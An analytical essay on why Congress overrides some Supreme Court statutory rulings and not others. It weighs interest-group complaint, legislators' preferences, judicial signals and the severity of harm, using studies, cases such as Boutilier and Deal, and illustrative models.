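Many companies require customers and employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The Supreme Court has enforced these terms broadly under the Federal Arbitration Act, a 1920s statute. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), restaurants and other merchants accused American Express of using its market power to charge them excessive fees. Their contracts barred group claims. Each merchant could recover at most $38,549, while the expert analysis needed to prove the case would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. The Court still enforced the contracts. The merchants faced the problem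 Olson described, in which a claim is worth pursuing for the group but not for any one member.

When Christiansen and Eskridge wrote in 2014, Congress had not pushed back against these rulings. They noted that the Court had also let arbitration agreements cover job discrimination claims. Employers might therefore use contracts to escape many of the protections workers had won through overrides.

Later events give their suspicion some support. In 2017 Congress repealed a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, that would have let bank customers sue as a group despite an arbitration clause. Businesses wanted the repeal and the agency opposed it, so agencies do not always win. In 2022, after several years of publicity about sexual harassment at work, Congress let people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement.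 Consumers with small claims have won no similar exception.

Christiansen and Eskridge also point out that business regulation makes up a much larger share of the Court's ordinary statutory cases than of the overrides. This gap would appear if business kept its victories off Congress's agenda, but also if Congress were content with most of the rulings. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a list of the overrides that groups sought but did not get.

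### Whether Congress reverses the rulings it dislikes

Legislators might also reverse a ruling that conflicts with their politics without outside encouragement. Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford (2014) tested this in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, using 5,484 decisions from 1946 to 1990, of which Congress overrode 197 (3.6%). Their count includes laws passed in response to 31 constitutional rulings, which the usual definition of an override leaves out, but they found much the same pattern among statutory rulings alone.

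They placed legislators and rulings on a single scale from liberal to conservative, giving each ruling the score of the middle justice in the majority that decided it. They then identified the legislators whose consent a bill needs. Ending debate usually requires sixty of the hundred senators, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers. Under a Democratic president, a bill therefore needs the sixtieth senator counting from the left. It must also satisfy the member of each chamber who would complete a two-thirds majority counting from the right, because the most liberal third of either chamber can sustain a veto. The more liberal of these two members is the pivotal member on the left.

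The pivotal members on the left and right mark the ends of a "gridlock interval." Congress cannot change a ruling inside the interval, because any change would make one of these members worse off. If the pivotal members have scores of −0.2 and 0.1, where negative numbers are liberal, Congress cannot change a ruling at 0. Both members would like to move a ruling at 0.2 or 0.4 to the left, but passing a law takes time and effort, so Uribe and colleagues expected Congress to give priority to the ruling at 0.4.

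They estimated how each ruling's odds of being overridden in a given year depended on its distance from the interval, controlling for its age, how often courts had cited it, and how many hearings Congress held on the subject. The coefficient on distance was 3.01, with a standard error of 0.83, so an extra distance of *d* multiplies the yearly odds by *e* to the power 3.01*d*. The ruling at 0.4 is 0.2 further out than the ruling at 0.2, so its odds are about 1.8 times as high.

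Most real differences are smaller. A difference in ideology of one standard deviation (0.085) raises the chance of an override by about 29%, but in the model an average ruling has only about a 1 in 4,500 chance of being overridden in a given year. For a ruling two standard deviations further from Congress than average, the chance is about 1 in 2,800. Age matters more, because each additional year cuts the odds for a recent ruling by roughly 17%, so a delay of about sixteen months cancels the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.

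Congress also rarely uses its chances to reverse rulings. In about half of the 115,033 observations, each covering one ruling in one year, the ruling lay outside the gridlock interval, so by this measure both pivotal members would have preferred to change it. Even if all 197 overrides came from that half, Congress acted on less than 0.4% of its opportunities. Ideology may protect some rulings, but something else must determine which of the others Congress reverses. Organized complaint could explain the difference, and so could the harm a ruling does, which Uribe and colleagues did not measure.

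Their estimates suggest that about 37% of the variation their measures leave unexplained comes from stable differences between rulings. A determined losing group would produce such differences, but so would a serious error or a badly drafted statute.

Uribe and colleagues also found that Congress apparently does not avoid overrides that the current Court would probably undo, although the estimate is imprecise and such situations made up only 2.5% of the observations. For example, after the Court protected flag burning in 1989, Congress quickly passed a law against it, which the Court struck down the following year. They conclude that legislators care more about taking a popular position than about what happens to the law. This is compatible with the complaint view, since a legislator can get credit for answering a complaint even if the answer achieves nothing.

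### Why studies of preferences disagree

An earlier study, Hettinger and Zorn's *Explaining the incidence and timing of congressional responses* (2005), reached a different conclusion after examining rulings in the areas that the judiciary committees handle. According to Christiansen and Eskridge's summary, the study found no link between ideological disagreement and the odds of an override, but Congress was more likely to override rulings that went against the federal government or drew a dissent.

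Part of the explanation may be that Hettinger and Zorn separated whether an override happens from when it happens. In simplified form:

chance of an override within *t* years = *p* × *F*(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that Congress ever overrides the ruling, and *F*(*t*) is the share of eventual overrides that come within *t* years. They found that features of the case were important to whether Congress overrode a ruling, while political conditions in Congress and the Court mattered most for when it did.

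The dispute over Lilly Ledbetter's pay shows how both findings could be right. In 2007 the Court ruled 5–4 that Ledbetter had complained too late about years of unequal pay at a Goodyear tire plant. The House passed a bill to reverse the ruling that year, but opponents blocked it in the Senate in 2008, and it became law only in January 2009, days after Barack Obama took office. Features of the case, including a forceful dissent, help explain why people wanted to reverse this ruling, and the 2008 election helps explain why they succeeded when they did. In a model of yearly odds like the one Uribe and colleagues used, an override like this would count as an effect of ideology, because it came when the ruling was far from the views of those in power. Under Hettinger and Zorn's method, the same fact could count as an effect on timing.

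The result also depends on which members are treated as pivotal. When Uribe and colleagues used the middle member of each chamber instead, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. They have good reasons to prefer a version that includes vetoes and filibusters, since both can stop a bill, but the result would be more secure if it held under every reasonable version.

A left-right scale may also miss the main disagreement between Congress and the Court. Christiansen and Eskridge found that in most fields the Court reads regulatory statutes narrowly and Congress responds by extending them, whichever party is in charge. A 1990 statute made it easier for plaintiffs to bring related claims together in federal court. A 2005 statute made it easier for companies to move class actions there from state courts that favored plaintiffs. Both gave federal judges more power, though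 the first was broadly liberal and the second conservative. If this is the usual pattern, studies that use only a left-right scale will underestimate how much preferences matter. Tax and copyright are exceptions, since Congress often responds to rulings in those fields by loosening the rules.

Legislators' preferences may also help explain why overrides became rarer. As the parties move apart, the gridlock interval widens and protects more rulings. Christiansen and Eskridge think polarization is only part of the answer, because Congress overrode 86 decisions between 1991 and 1998, when the parties were already bitterly divided. They put more weight on a change in Congress's agenda, which shifted after 2001 toward terrorism, trade and tax cuts, where court rulings matter less. Neither explanation gives interest groups much of a role in how many overrides Congress passes, though groups may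 still influence which rulings it overrides.

### What judges signal

Judges may also draw attention to a ruling by disagreeing about it or by asking Congress to change it. Christiansen and Eskridge compared how often such features appeared in overridden rulings and in other rulings. The last column below is calculated from their figures using the formula for relative chance.

| Feature of the ruling | Share of overridden rulings | Share of comparison rulings | Approximate relative chance of an override |
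|---|---|---|---|
| Close vote (a majority of five or six justices, or no majority opinion) | 49% | 40% | 1.4 |
| Government's reading lost | About 50% | About 31% | 2.2 |
| Reasoning relied heavily on the rest of the same act | Over 40% | 10% | 6 |
| Majority or concurring opinion invited an override | 20% | 2% | 8 |

Christiansen and Eskridge describe these as correlations and say they "do not offer a causal account." They also examined each feature separately, although several often occur together. *Silkwood*, for example, combined a close vote with a government loss and reasoning based on the rest of the act.

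Judges' invitations have the strongest association with overrides. The comparison figure covers only rulings that Congress let stand, so the estimate in the table assumes that Congress overrides 6.5% of all rulings, the rate in Eskridge's 1991 comparison set. On that assumption, Congress overrode about 40% of rulings with an invitation and about 5% of the rest. But four-fifths of the overridden rulings had no invitation, so invitations cannot explain most overrides.

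The best-known invitation came in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Court stopped a federal agency from finishing a $100 million dam because the dam threatened the snail darter, an endangered fish. Both the majority and a dissent urged Congress to change the result. Within months Congress created a process for exempting projects from the Endangered Species Act. That process did not save the dam, so Congress passed another law that did. The justices' plea may have helped, but the losing party was a government agency with an expensive, unfinished dam, and it would probably have gone to Congress anyway.

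Invitations may also reflect lobbying that began before the ruling. Christiansen and Eskridge cite a 1999 study by Lori Hausegger and Lawrence Baum, who found that the Court is more likely to invite an override when many outside groups have filed briefs or when justices in the majority think their own result is unjust. Overrides could therefore follow invitations because groups were already active, because the ruling did obvious harm, or because the justices persuaded Congress.

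The effect of dissents is similarly hard to isolate. When a dissent strongly urged Congress to act, half of the overrides came within 1.5 years, compared with 5 years when no dissent did. The average times were 5.5 and nearly 11 years, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. A dissent can give the losing side a clear explanation of what went wrong and a respected ally to quote. But Christiansen and Eskridge acknowledge that justices may save their strongest dissents for issues Congress already cares about.

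The finding on legal reasoning bears more directly on whether Congress corrects mistakes. The overridden rulings relied more heavily on inferring the meaning of a phrase from how the rest of the same act uses it, which assumes that Congress writes more consistently than it does. If this assumption often misleads judges, Congress may be reversing misreadings. But the overridden rulings also relied more heavily on precedent, legislative history and the purpose of the statute, so they may simply have been harder cases. Researchers also coded the overridden and comparison rulings in separate studies, and may have recorded minor arguments more often in one of them.

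A prediction by Christiansen and Eskridge offers a test of these signals. They considered *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), which narrowed employers' responsibility for harassment by supervisors, a prime candidate for an override. The vote was close, the government's reading lost, the Court's reasoning drew on the rest of the statute, the ruling limited regulation, and a dissent asked Congress to step in. Congress did not override the ruling during the rest of the decade. Christiansen and Eskridge had said in advance that this outcome would suggest a lasting decline in overrides. The case shows that a ruling with all these signals can stand, though one failed prediction does not refute a set of correlations.

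*Judicial Decisions as Legislation* (Staudt, Lindstädt and O'Connor, 2007) studied how Congress responded to the Supreme Court's tax rulings between 1954 and 2005. As Christiansen and Eskridge summarize the results, press coverage and a divided vote each made an override modestly more likely, while an explicit invitation to override had a much stronger association. Coverage might help people who have no lobbyist, but organized groups also seek publicity, so coverage may partly measure their mobilization.

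Staudt and colleagues also found that Congress was nearly as likely to write a tax ruling into law as to reverse it. Congressional attention therefore does not always help the losing side, because a committee that follows the courts closely may agree with the justices and make the ruling harder to undo.

### Whether groups that file briefs get overrides

The closest available measure of group activity is the number of amicus, or friend-of-the-court, briefs, which outside people and organizations file to advise the judges in a case. Christiansen and Eskridge expected Congress to override rulings more often when they attracted many briefs, especially if most supported the losing side.

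Christiansen and Eskridge found no such pattern. The overridden rulings had attracted 3.5 briefs on average, the same as a sample of statutory cases from every fifth Supreme Court Term after 1965, once the sample was weighted to match the decades in which the overrides occurred. The unweighted sample averaged 5.3 briefs, but that figure is misleading because groups file many more briefs than they used to and the overridden rulings tend to be older. Among the overridden rulings, slightly more briefs supported the losing side than the winning side, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

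This result is probably the hardest to reconcile with the complaint view, under which overrides should be more common where more groups took an interest. Defenders of that view could reply that groups that filed briefs for the winning side will later fight an override, so a high total may indicate an evenly matched contest. However, Christiansen and Eskridge also counted each side's briefs separately and still found no significant difference.

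A better defense is that groups file briefs before the ruling, and the complaint view is about what they do afterward. The coalition that got Congress to reverse *Gilbert*, the pregnancy ruling, formed only after the case was lost. A simple count also gives a brief from a small association the same weight as one from the Solicitor General. In *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991), the Court refused to let people who won civil rights cases recover the cost of expert witnesses. The case drew only two significant amicus briefs, one on each side. Congress reversed the ruling within the year in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, for which a large coalition was already campaigning.

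The briefs are therefore a reason to doubt that general interest among organized groups makes an override more likely, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a campaign after the ruling.

Nourse offers a way to combine these explanations. A ruling must first get onto Congress's agenda, through pressure from an interest group, public outcry or one person's efforts. Legislators must then agree on a change that can win sixty votes in the Senate, which usually takes support from both parties. Complaints, dissents and invitations can help a ruling get noticed, while legislators' preferences matter more for getting the votes. A federal agency can help with both, because it has regular contact with committees and a president who can sign or veto the bill. Nourse presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it, but it fits the large number of rulings that Congress seems willing to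 change and never does. It also implies that an error can survive because nobody has brought it to legislators' attention, even when most of them would agree to fix it.

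## The view that competition among groups corrects errors well enough

An error that nobody brings to Congress can last indefinitely, but defenders of the override process argue that somebody usually will bring it, because the people a ruling hurts have a reason to complain. Their argument rests on what political scientists call pluralism, the theory that policy results from competition among many groups, none of which always wins. Pluralists argue that the group that lost in court tells legislators what the ruling does, and that its opponents expose any exaggeration. They also argue that a group with no voice today can organize and win later.

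Pluralists can accept that Congress often gets things wrong at first, as long as harmful rulings eventually attract complaints. The record of losing groups is only weak evidence against their view, because business often loses and even diffuse citizens got hearings on almost a third of the rulings against them. The objection is stronger if some injured people never organize, or organize only after the ruling has done most of its harm.

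### How a hearing can change minds

A court decides a case mainly on what the two sides put before it. A congressional committee can call anyone and ask how a ruling affects people who were not part of the lawsuit. Congress can therefore learn things the judges did not know.

The simplest accounts of lobbying don't include learning. Each group knows what it wants, each legislator wants votes, and a hearing only reveals which side is stronger. Eskridge's 1991 study offered an alternative based on information, in which hearings can change what groups and legislators want. An employers' association might learn that a proposed rule would cost its members less than they feared, and drop its opposition. A legislator who had never thought about a ruling might learn that it hurts constituents.

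An invented example shows what opponents add. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a ruling does serious harm, and the losing group will say that it does in either case. The group's testimony is then worthless. But suppose opponents can expose 80% of false claims and never discredit a true one. If the claim survives the hearing, the chance that the harm is serious is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

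If the opponents have little money and can expose only 20% of false claims, the figure is about 0.56. Pluralists therefore have good reason to want strong groups on both sides of a dispute.

Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose the people a ruling affects never complain about trivial harm and complain about serious harm 90% of the time. A legislator who hears nothing can lower the estimated chance of serious harm from 50% to about 9%. If those people managed to complain about serious harm only 10% of the time, silence should lower the estimate only to about 47%. A legislator who is as reassured by silence from migrant farm workers as by silence from a trade association will therefore be wrong about the farm workers much more often.

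### What Barnes tested

Barnes (2004), in *Overruled?*, examined whether overrides clarify the law, reverse objectionable readings of statutes and broaden deliberation on disputed issues, as pluralists hope they do. He studied laws that explicitly try to reverse or modify a court's reading, which avoids the problem of statutes that displaced a ruling by accident.

Barnes tested whether overrides clarify the law by looking at whether they increase agreement among judges. This is a sensible test because people can plan around a rule more easily if every court applies it the same way. But scholars disagree about whether a new statute can produce such agreement, and *Overruled?* illustrates why with a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit. On the strictest view of law, a judge checks the driver's speed and imposes the fine. Yet the limit as written also covers a police officer chasing a suspect, an ambulance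 driver on the way to a hospital and a parent late to collect a child from school. Most judges would hesitate to fine all of them, and the text provides no basis for deciding whom to excuse.

Legislators could add an exemption for emergency vehicles, which would settle the ambulance case but leave the parent's case open and might create a new argument about a doctor driving a private car. Political scientists who explain rulings by the judges' own politics are even more skeptical. They expect judges to work around a text they dislike, and when judges agree after an override, these scholars suspect that the judges share the same politics. Barnes assumes that overrides *can* increase agreement and treats whether they do as an empirical question.

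The book also sorts overrides into scenarios according to the relations between Congress and the courts that lie behind them. A simple grid, which combines the questions about deliberation and agreement, shows why pluralists need good answers to both:

| | Judges agree afterward | Judges still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Competing groups took part** | The outcome pluralists want | Congress may have chosen vague words as a compromise and left the dispute to the courts |
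| **One group dominated** | The law is clear, but it may serve only that group | Even the winning group gets an uncertain benefit |

Agreement among judges is therefore no evidence that a law is fair, since a harsh rule can be perfectly clear.

Barnes reached a fairly hopeful conclusion, although judges often continued to disagree after Congress had acted. Maltzman (2004), reviewing the book in *Perspectives on Politics*, thought it made a persuasive case that American politics may be healthier than people usually recognize. The review also notes a weakness in standard theories of Congress and the courts, which assume that each branch understands the other's intentions and capabilities. In practice, legislators cannot fully predict how judges will read a new law, and judges cannot predict how legislators will respond to a ruling. This is also a problem for pluralists, because a fair contest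 between groups achieves little if the courts misunderstand the result.

Barnes's evidence on lobbying is narrower than the word "pluralism" suggests. It can show whether a range of groups took part when Congress acted, but not how many injured groups never reached Congress. None of the book's three questions concerns how serious an error is, so a reading may be "objectionable" because it ruins lives or because it annoys a well-connected industry. Even if Barnes is right on every point, organized complaint could still decide which rulings Congress takes up.

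### Whether overrides take hold in the courts

Later research gives more reason to doubt that an override settles a dispute. *After the Override* (Broughman and Widiss, 2017) compares Supreme Court decisions that Congress overrode with decisions that the Court itself overruled and with similar decisions that nobody reversed. It counts each decision's "net citations," which are other courts' positive or neutral citations minus their negative ones, usually from five years before the reversal to ten years after it. It then divides the yearly average after the reversal by the yearly average before.

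Suppose courts cited a decision 100 times a year before an override, never negatively. Afterward they cite it 70 times a year without criticism and 10 times with a warning that the law has changed. The ratio is (70 − 10)/100, or 0.6. Courts cite most decisions less as the decisions age, so this ratio is meaningful only when compared with the ratio for decisions that nobody reversed.

*Communication Breakdown* (Widiss 2020) reports that net citations to a decision fell quickly after the Court overruled it. When Congress overrode a decision, net citations followed almost the same path as those to decisions that were still good law. The difference remained when the researchers compared reversals of similar depth, and when they left out the first two years, when many courts were still properly applying the old rule to old events. Citation counts cannot prove that a particular judge made a mistake,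 since part of a decision may survive an override. Still, citations should have dropped much more if overrides worked as Congress intends.

Widiss thinks ignorance explains most of this. Lawyers use two commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, to check whether a precedent is still valid, and both rely mainly on what later courts have written about it. On average, more than four years pass before either service flags an overridden decision at all.

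The delay is shorter when Congress has openly condemned a decision. The services often flag such decisions within months, and citations to them fall faster. So groups that campaigned against a specific ruling are more likely to see courts apply the new law than people who benefit from a quiet change inside a larger bill.

Having a good lawyer matters as well, because judges depend heavily on litigants to point out the relevant law. In 2008 Congress passed a law rejecting the Supreme Court's narrow definition of disability. The law had strong bipartisan support and plenty of press coverage, but Widiss found that some judges kept using the old definition for years. Some of the people who would have benefited from the new definition had no lawyer to point it out.

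### *Boutilier* and the 23-year wait

*Boutilier v. INS* (1967) illustrates the claim that excluded groups can organize later. Clive Boutilier, a Canadian living in New York, applied for US citizenship, and in 1964 the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) questioned him about his sexual history. He said he had sex three or four times a year, sometimes with men and sometimes with women, according to the historian Marc Stein's account on OutHistory. The Public Health Service assessed his file and classified him as a "psychopathic personality, sexual deviate." The 1952 immigration act excluded anyone "afflicted with psychopathic personality," so the INS ordered him deported.

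The Supreme Court upheld the order by six votes to three. According to EBSCO's summary of the case, Justice Tom Clark relied on Congress's broad power to decide which foreigners may enter, and on the history of the 1952 act. Clark thought this history left no doubt that Congress had meant the phrase to cover gay people. He was probably right, because the Public Health Service had told Congress at the time that the wording was broad enough to do so. *Boutilier* was an error in the sense that it did serious harm to people who had done nothing to deserve it, but it may not have been one if judicial error means departing from what the enacting legislature wanted.

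A car hit Boutilier in New York and left him in a coma for several weeks. History News Network reports that some of his relatives believed he had tried to kill himself. The INS let him stay until November 1968, when his mother, a nurse, took him back to Canada. He died in a home for people with disabilities in 2003.

Congress had already acted quickly on this subject. In 1962 a federal appeals court ruled that "psychopathic personality" was too vague a ground for deporting a gay man, and in 1965 Congress added the words "sexual deviation" to the law. When a federal appeals court decided *In the Matter of Petition for Naturalization of Richard John Longstaff* in 1983, it could cite both *Boutilier* and the new wording. Congress took 23 years to reverse *Boutilier*, which hurt gay immigrants, compared with the three years it took to respond to the 1962 ruling that had helped them.

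Nobody campaigned seriously for an override in the first years after *Boutilier* because, according to Eskridge, gay people were afraid to organize. In 1967 sex between men was a crime in every state except Illinois, and the federal government refused to employ people it knew to be gay. Immigrants had even more to fear, because complaining publicly about the exclusion would mean admitting to the grounds for it. *Lesbian/Gay Rights and Immigration Policy* (1995) notes that some of the earliest gay organizations had invited speakers who told members that they were sick and immoral. Members who half believed that the exclusion was right were unlikely to campaign against it.

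Medical opinion changed before the law did. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental illness in 1973, after several years of protests and arguments from gay activists. By 1977 the National Gay Task Force, a lobbying organization, was meeting with aides to President Jimmy Carter. The aides did more for the group than Carter could easily have admitted in public.

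The exclusion was still dividing families. In June 1977 the INS refused an immigrant visa to Zenaida Porte Rebultan, a Filipino woman, because she acknowledged that she was a lesbian. Her whole immediate family had already settled in the United States. Her brother Stanley wrote to the secretary of state, the American ambassador in Manila, the Psychiatric Association and Senator Alan Cranston, among others. He could complain more safely than she could, since he was already in the country and the law did not threaten him.

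In July 1979 the task force sent the Department of Justice a memorandum on the exclusion. About three weeks later Surgeon General Julius Richmond told the Public Health Service to stop certifying immigrants as mentally ill merely because they were gay. This removed the medical basis for the policy but left the statute in place, and the Justice Department decided that the INS still had to enforce it. In 1980 the Carter administration supported a bill to change the statute, despite the department's concerns about the wording, but Congress did not pass it.

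The courts then divided. In 1983 one federal appeals court held that the INS could not exclude a gay visitor without a medical certificate. In *Longstaff*, decided the same year, another court held that the INS needed no certificate and denied a gay man citizenship. Both courts said they were deferring to the INS, but the first deferred to its long-standing practice and the second to its new position. The law now depended on where a case arose. An override should clear up that kind of confusion, but Congress waited another seven years to act.

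The Immigration Act of 1990 finally removed the old categories. It made a mental disorder a ground for exclusion only if it goes with behavior that may threaten someone's safety, welfare or property. Health exclusions must also follow the Public Health Service's regulations, so immigration officials can no longer rely on a diagnosis that doctors have abandoned.

### Two readings of the case

Pluralists can cite nearly every step in this history as support for their view. A group that had almost no influence in 1967 built organizations, won over the psychiatrists, got access to the White House and eventually changed the law. The override also reflected better information. Legislators in 1952 had relied on medical advice that most psychiatrists later rejected, and the 1990 law tied exclusion to behavior and public health instead of identity.

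People who think organized complaint drives overrides can argue from the same case that severity alone cannot explain when Congress reversed the ruling. If severity means the harm to each person the rule affected, such as deportation or separation from family, the ruling was about as severe in 1967 as in 1989. Yet Congress did nothing for those people while they were silent.

Organization and information are harder to choose between because they developed together. Activists helped to change psychiatric opinion, which then gave them a much better argument. Neither was enough to produce a quick override. The new law came seventeen years after the psychiatrists' decision and ten years after the group had lobbyists, a sympathetic administration and a bill. Simple versions of the two views do not easily explain that last decade. The delay makes more sense if legislators' own preferences could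 hold up a change that a well-informed and organized group wanted.

The wait itself also did serious harm. Nobody knows how many people the rule harmed over those 23 years. In 1987 the government refused 76 visas under the paragraph that covered "sexual deviation," but that paragraph covered other conditions too. The figure also excludes people who lied on their applications and lived with the risk of discovery, as well as those who never applied. Counting *Boutilier* as a success for competition because Congress eventually reversed it ignores this harm, which the 1990 law could not undo.

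### Women and minorities in Congress

*Boutilier* is only one case, but Christiansen and Eskridge found a broader pattern that seems to support the pluralists. Women, racial minorities and disabled people did better in Congress than in the Supreme Court. Examples include the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, the Voting Rights Act amendments of 1982 and the disability law of 2008.

The finding surprised them because it reverses a famous idea in American law. In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might need to apply stricter review to laws that burden "discrete and insular minorities," whom ordinary politics may fail to protect. On this theory, minorities should lose in legislatures and turn to the courts for help, but in the override record they more often lost in court and went to Congress.

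Christiansen and Eskridge attribute this to social movements, which changed the country's political culture. Once most voters accept that employers should not discriminate, a legislator takes a risk by defending a ruling that makes discrimination easier. The group may then need less money and fewer lobbyists than a trade association would. Christiansen and Eskridge also found that conservative policies did almost as well as liberal ones when Congress overrode the Court, so the process was open to groups on both sides.

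Some of the pattern may come from how researchers choose the cases. A list of overrides leaves out the losses that Congress let stand, so the groups on it will often have lost in court and won in Congress. In Eskridge's earlier comparison set, which included such losses, racial minorities' override rate was slightly below average. That set ended too early to include the late-1980s rulings that Congress reversed in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so the rate may have improved since. But a few large civil rights acts can account for many overrides without proving that minorities could usually get a harmful ruling reversed.

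Employers opposed many of these overrides, so the finding refutes a crude version of the lobbying view, in which the richest groups always get their way. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that Congress responds to organized complaint, because a social movement is organized complaint on a very large scale. Women and racial minorities won in Congress after decades of marches, lawsuits, voter registration and lobbying.

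A sharper test would be whether Congress protects these groups even when nobody campaigns against a particular ruling. It should do so if the movements changed political culture so thoroughly that legislators act without prompting. The Black workers who lost *American Tobacco* after their union allies deserted them did not even get a hearing, which suggests that a sympathetic culture is not always enough. But one case cannot settle the matter, and this one came early in the period that Christiansen and Eskridge studied.

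They describe the override process as open and deliberative, with the leading interested groups well represented, and they tentatively conclude that most overrides improve public policy. This judgment applies best to groups that already have people to represent them.

They propose only a modest reform. If six justices certified that an issue in a statutory case deserved Congress's attention, and committees in both chambers approved a bill, each chamber would have to vote on it without a filibuster. This would help with rulings like *Illinois Brick*, where opponents can defeat a popular bill by delaying it. It would have done little for Boutilier, because three of the justices who ruled against him would have had to join the three dissenters in certifying the issue, and the committees would then have had to approve a bill that hardly anyone dared to ask for.

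## Whether the harm a ruling does predicts its reversal

*Boutilier* did serious harm for 23 years before Congress reversed it, but one case isn't enough to tell how much the severity of harm usually affects reversal. Researchers would have to rate the harm each ruling does and check whether Congress reverses the most harmful ones more often. No published study of overrides appears to have done this.

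Christiansen and Eskridge's detailed records of each override come closest to measuring the harm a ruling does. They noted who gained and who lost, whether policy moved left or right, and how thoroughly the statute displaced the ruling, from adding an exception to rejecting the Court's reasoning as well as its result. They also tracked how judges applied each new provision, to help judge how much it mattered. But all of this describes what happened after Congress decided to act, and the extent of an override may not reflect the harm the ruling did. Congress may completely reverse a trivial ruling because nobody defends it, and may add only a small exception to a disastrous one or leave it alone.

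### What can stand in for severity

Researchers have no direct rating of a ruling's harm, so they have to rely on substitutes. These capture some of the harm, but each would give a low score to some very harmful rulings.

| Substitute | What it measures fairly well | A grave harm that could score low |
|---|---|---|
| Divided vote | How uncertain the law was | A cruel result that the statute plainly requires |
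| Press coverage | How easily journalists can explain the ruling | Lost retirement income after a technical pension ruling |
| Number of briefs | How many organizations cared before the ruling | Harm to people who have no organization |
| Money at stake | Losses that have a price | Deportation or extra years in prison |
| Amount of litigation | How often people go to court over a statute | Harm to people who cannot afford a lawyer |

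Close votes and press coverage are both modestly associated with overrides, but the number of briefs is not. All three are poor substitutes for a direct measure of harm, so they could understate or overstate how much harm matters. Suppose half the variation in press coverage reflects harm and the other half is luck, such as whether a ruling came out on a busy news day. Coverage would then predict overrides only about half as strongly as harm does. If the other half instead reflects the work of public relations staff, coverage could predict overrides even if Congress paid no attention to harm.

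Money is probably the best of these measures in tax and bankruptcy, where most losses are financial. Even there, the total doesn't show whether many people lost a little or a few were ruined.

The amount of litigation has the clearest link to overrides. Christiansen and Eskridge rated how often Congress had overridden rulings on each of the nineteen federal statutes that produced the most Supreme Court litigation under Chief Justice William Rehnquist. Of the ten most litigated, six had high or very high override activity and two had moderate activity. Part of this link arises simply because statutes that produce more rulings give Congress more to override. People also bring more lawsuits when they have the money.

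### A model of reporting, hearing and blocking

A simple model shows how severe harm could go uncorrected even if no legislator is indifferent to it:

chance of correction = *r* × *h* × *u*

Here *r* is the chance that someone reports the harm to Congress, *h* is the chance that legislators take a report seriously, and *u* is the chance that opponents then fail to block a bill. Severity can matter only by changing one of these three factors.

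Suppose one ruling costs 1,000 farm workers $20,000 each in unpaid wages, which is most of a year's pay for many of them, and another costs four manufacturers $1 million each. All the figures below are invented.

| | Farm workers | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $20 million | $4 million |
| Chance of a report (*r*) | 10% | 95% |
| Chance that legislators take it seriously (*h*) | 20% | 60% |
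| Chance that opponents fail to block (*u*) | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of correction | 1% | 17% |

The manufacturers face tougher opposition and have lost a fifth as much, but they are about 17 times as likely to get the ruling reversed. If legislators became twice as attentive to the farm workers' reports, the workers' chance of a reversal would rise only to 2%, because hardly any complaints would reach the legislators. If a legal aid office raised the chance of a report to 80%, the workers' chance of a reversal would rise to 8%.

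In the model's terms, Eskridge's hearing rates combine *r* and *h*, because a hearing usually means both that somebody reported a problem and that a committee listened. When a ruling gets no hearing, we can't tell from the rate whether the losers stayed silent or were ignored. The remedy would be to help them complain in the first case and to find them a more receptive audience in the second.

A committee can also search for harms itself, which helps most when those harmed are least likely to complain. If it has a chance *p* of finding a harm that nobody reports, *r* becomes *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. With a *p* of 50%, the farm workers' chance of getting noticed rises from 10% to 55%, while the manufacturers' rises only from 95% to 97.5%.

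### Severe harm can itself produce complaints

People with a serious injury often organize, although the farm workers' example assumes that they may stay quiet. The coalition against *Gilbert* formed because the ruling threatened the income of women who became pregnant. If severe harm makes people lobby, a strong link between lobbying and correction does not prove that severity is irrelevant.

Suppose severe rulings have a 60% chance of producing an organized campaign and mild ones have a 10% chance. Congress reverses 20% of the rulings that face a campaign and 1% of the rest, whatever their severity. Then

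severe rulings: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 12.4%

mild rulings: 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.9%

Severe rulings are more than four times as likely to be reversed as mild ones. But a researcher who compared only rulings that had faced a campaign would find that 20% of each kind were reversed, and might wrongly conclude that harm makes no difference.

Now suppose the losers are poor and scattered, so that severe harm raises their chance of organizing only from 10% to 15%. The chance of reversal for a severe ruling falls to about 3.9%, barely above the rate for a mild one. Even though legislators in this example treat every campaign alike, the severity of the harm affects the chance of reversal for one kind of loser but hardly changes it for the other.

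Pluralists and their critics therefore disagree mainly about how reliably harm leads to complaints. A ruling that hurts few people can also draw loud complaints, as *Stencel* did after military contractors lost the case.

### Criminal defendants

Criminal law is a good place to look for severe harm because people who lose criminal cases can spend years in prison. Eskridge's 1991 study counted 18 criminal law overrides between 1967 and 1990, and 15 of them reversed rulings against law enforcement. If Congress had been equally likely to help either side, a split at least this favorable to law enforcement would occur about 0.4% of the time.

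The true imbalance may be greater, because defendants probably lost more cases than prosecutors did. The government won almost 70% of statutory cases. If that rate also held in criminal cases, defendants lost more than twice as often as prosecutors but got a fifth as many overrides, which means prosecutors got nearly 12 times as many overrides per loss.

Two rulings on the same part of a federal gun law illustrate the contrast. The law adds a mandatory prison term for using or carrying a gun during a drug or violent crime. In *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a person does not "use" a gun merely by keeping it near drugs, so prosecutors could no longer get the extra term for a gun in a locked trunk. Congress overrode the ruling in less than three years by extending the law to people who possess a gun to further such a crime.

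In *Deal v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a gun conviction could count as a "second or subsequent conviction," which carried a much longer term, even if the first conviction came from the same trial. Thomas Deal had robbed six banks with a gun and had no earlier conviction under the gun law, but he received 105 years on the gun counts alone. Under the same reading, a judge later had to sentence Weldon Angelos to 55 years for three gun counts connected to marijuana sales. Congress did not change the rule until the First Step Act of 2018, more than 25 years after *Deal*, and the change did not apply to people already sentenced.

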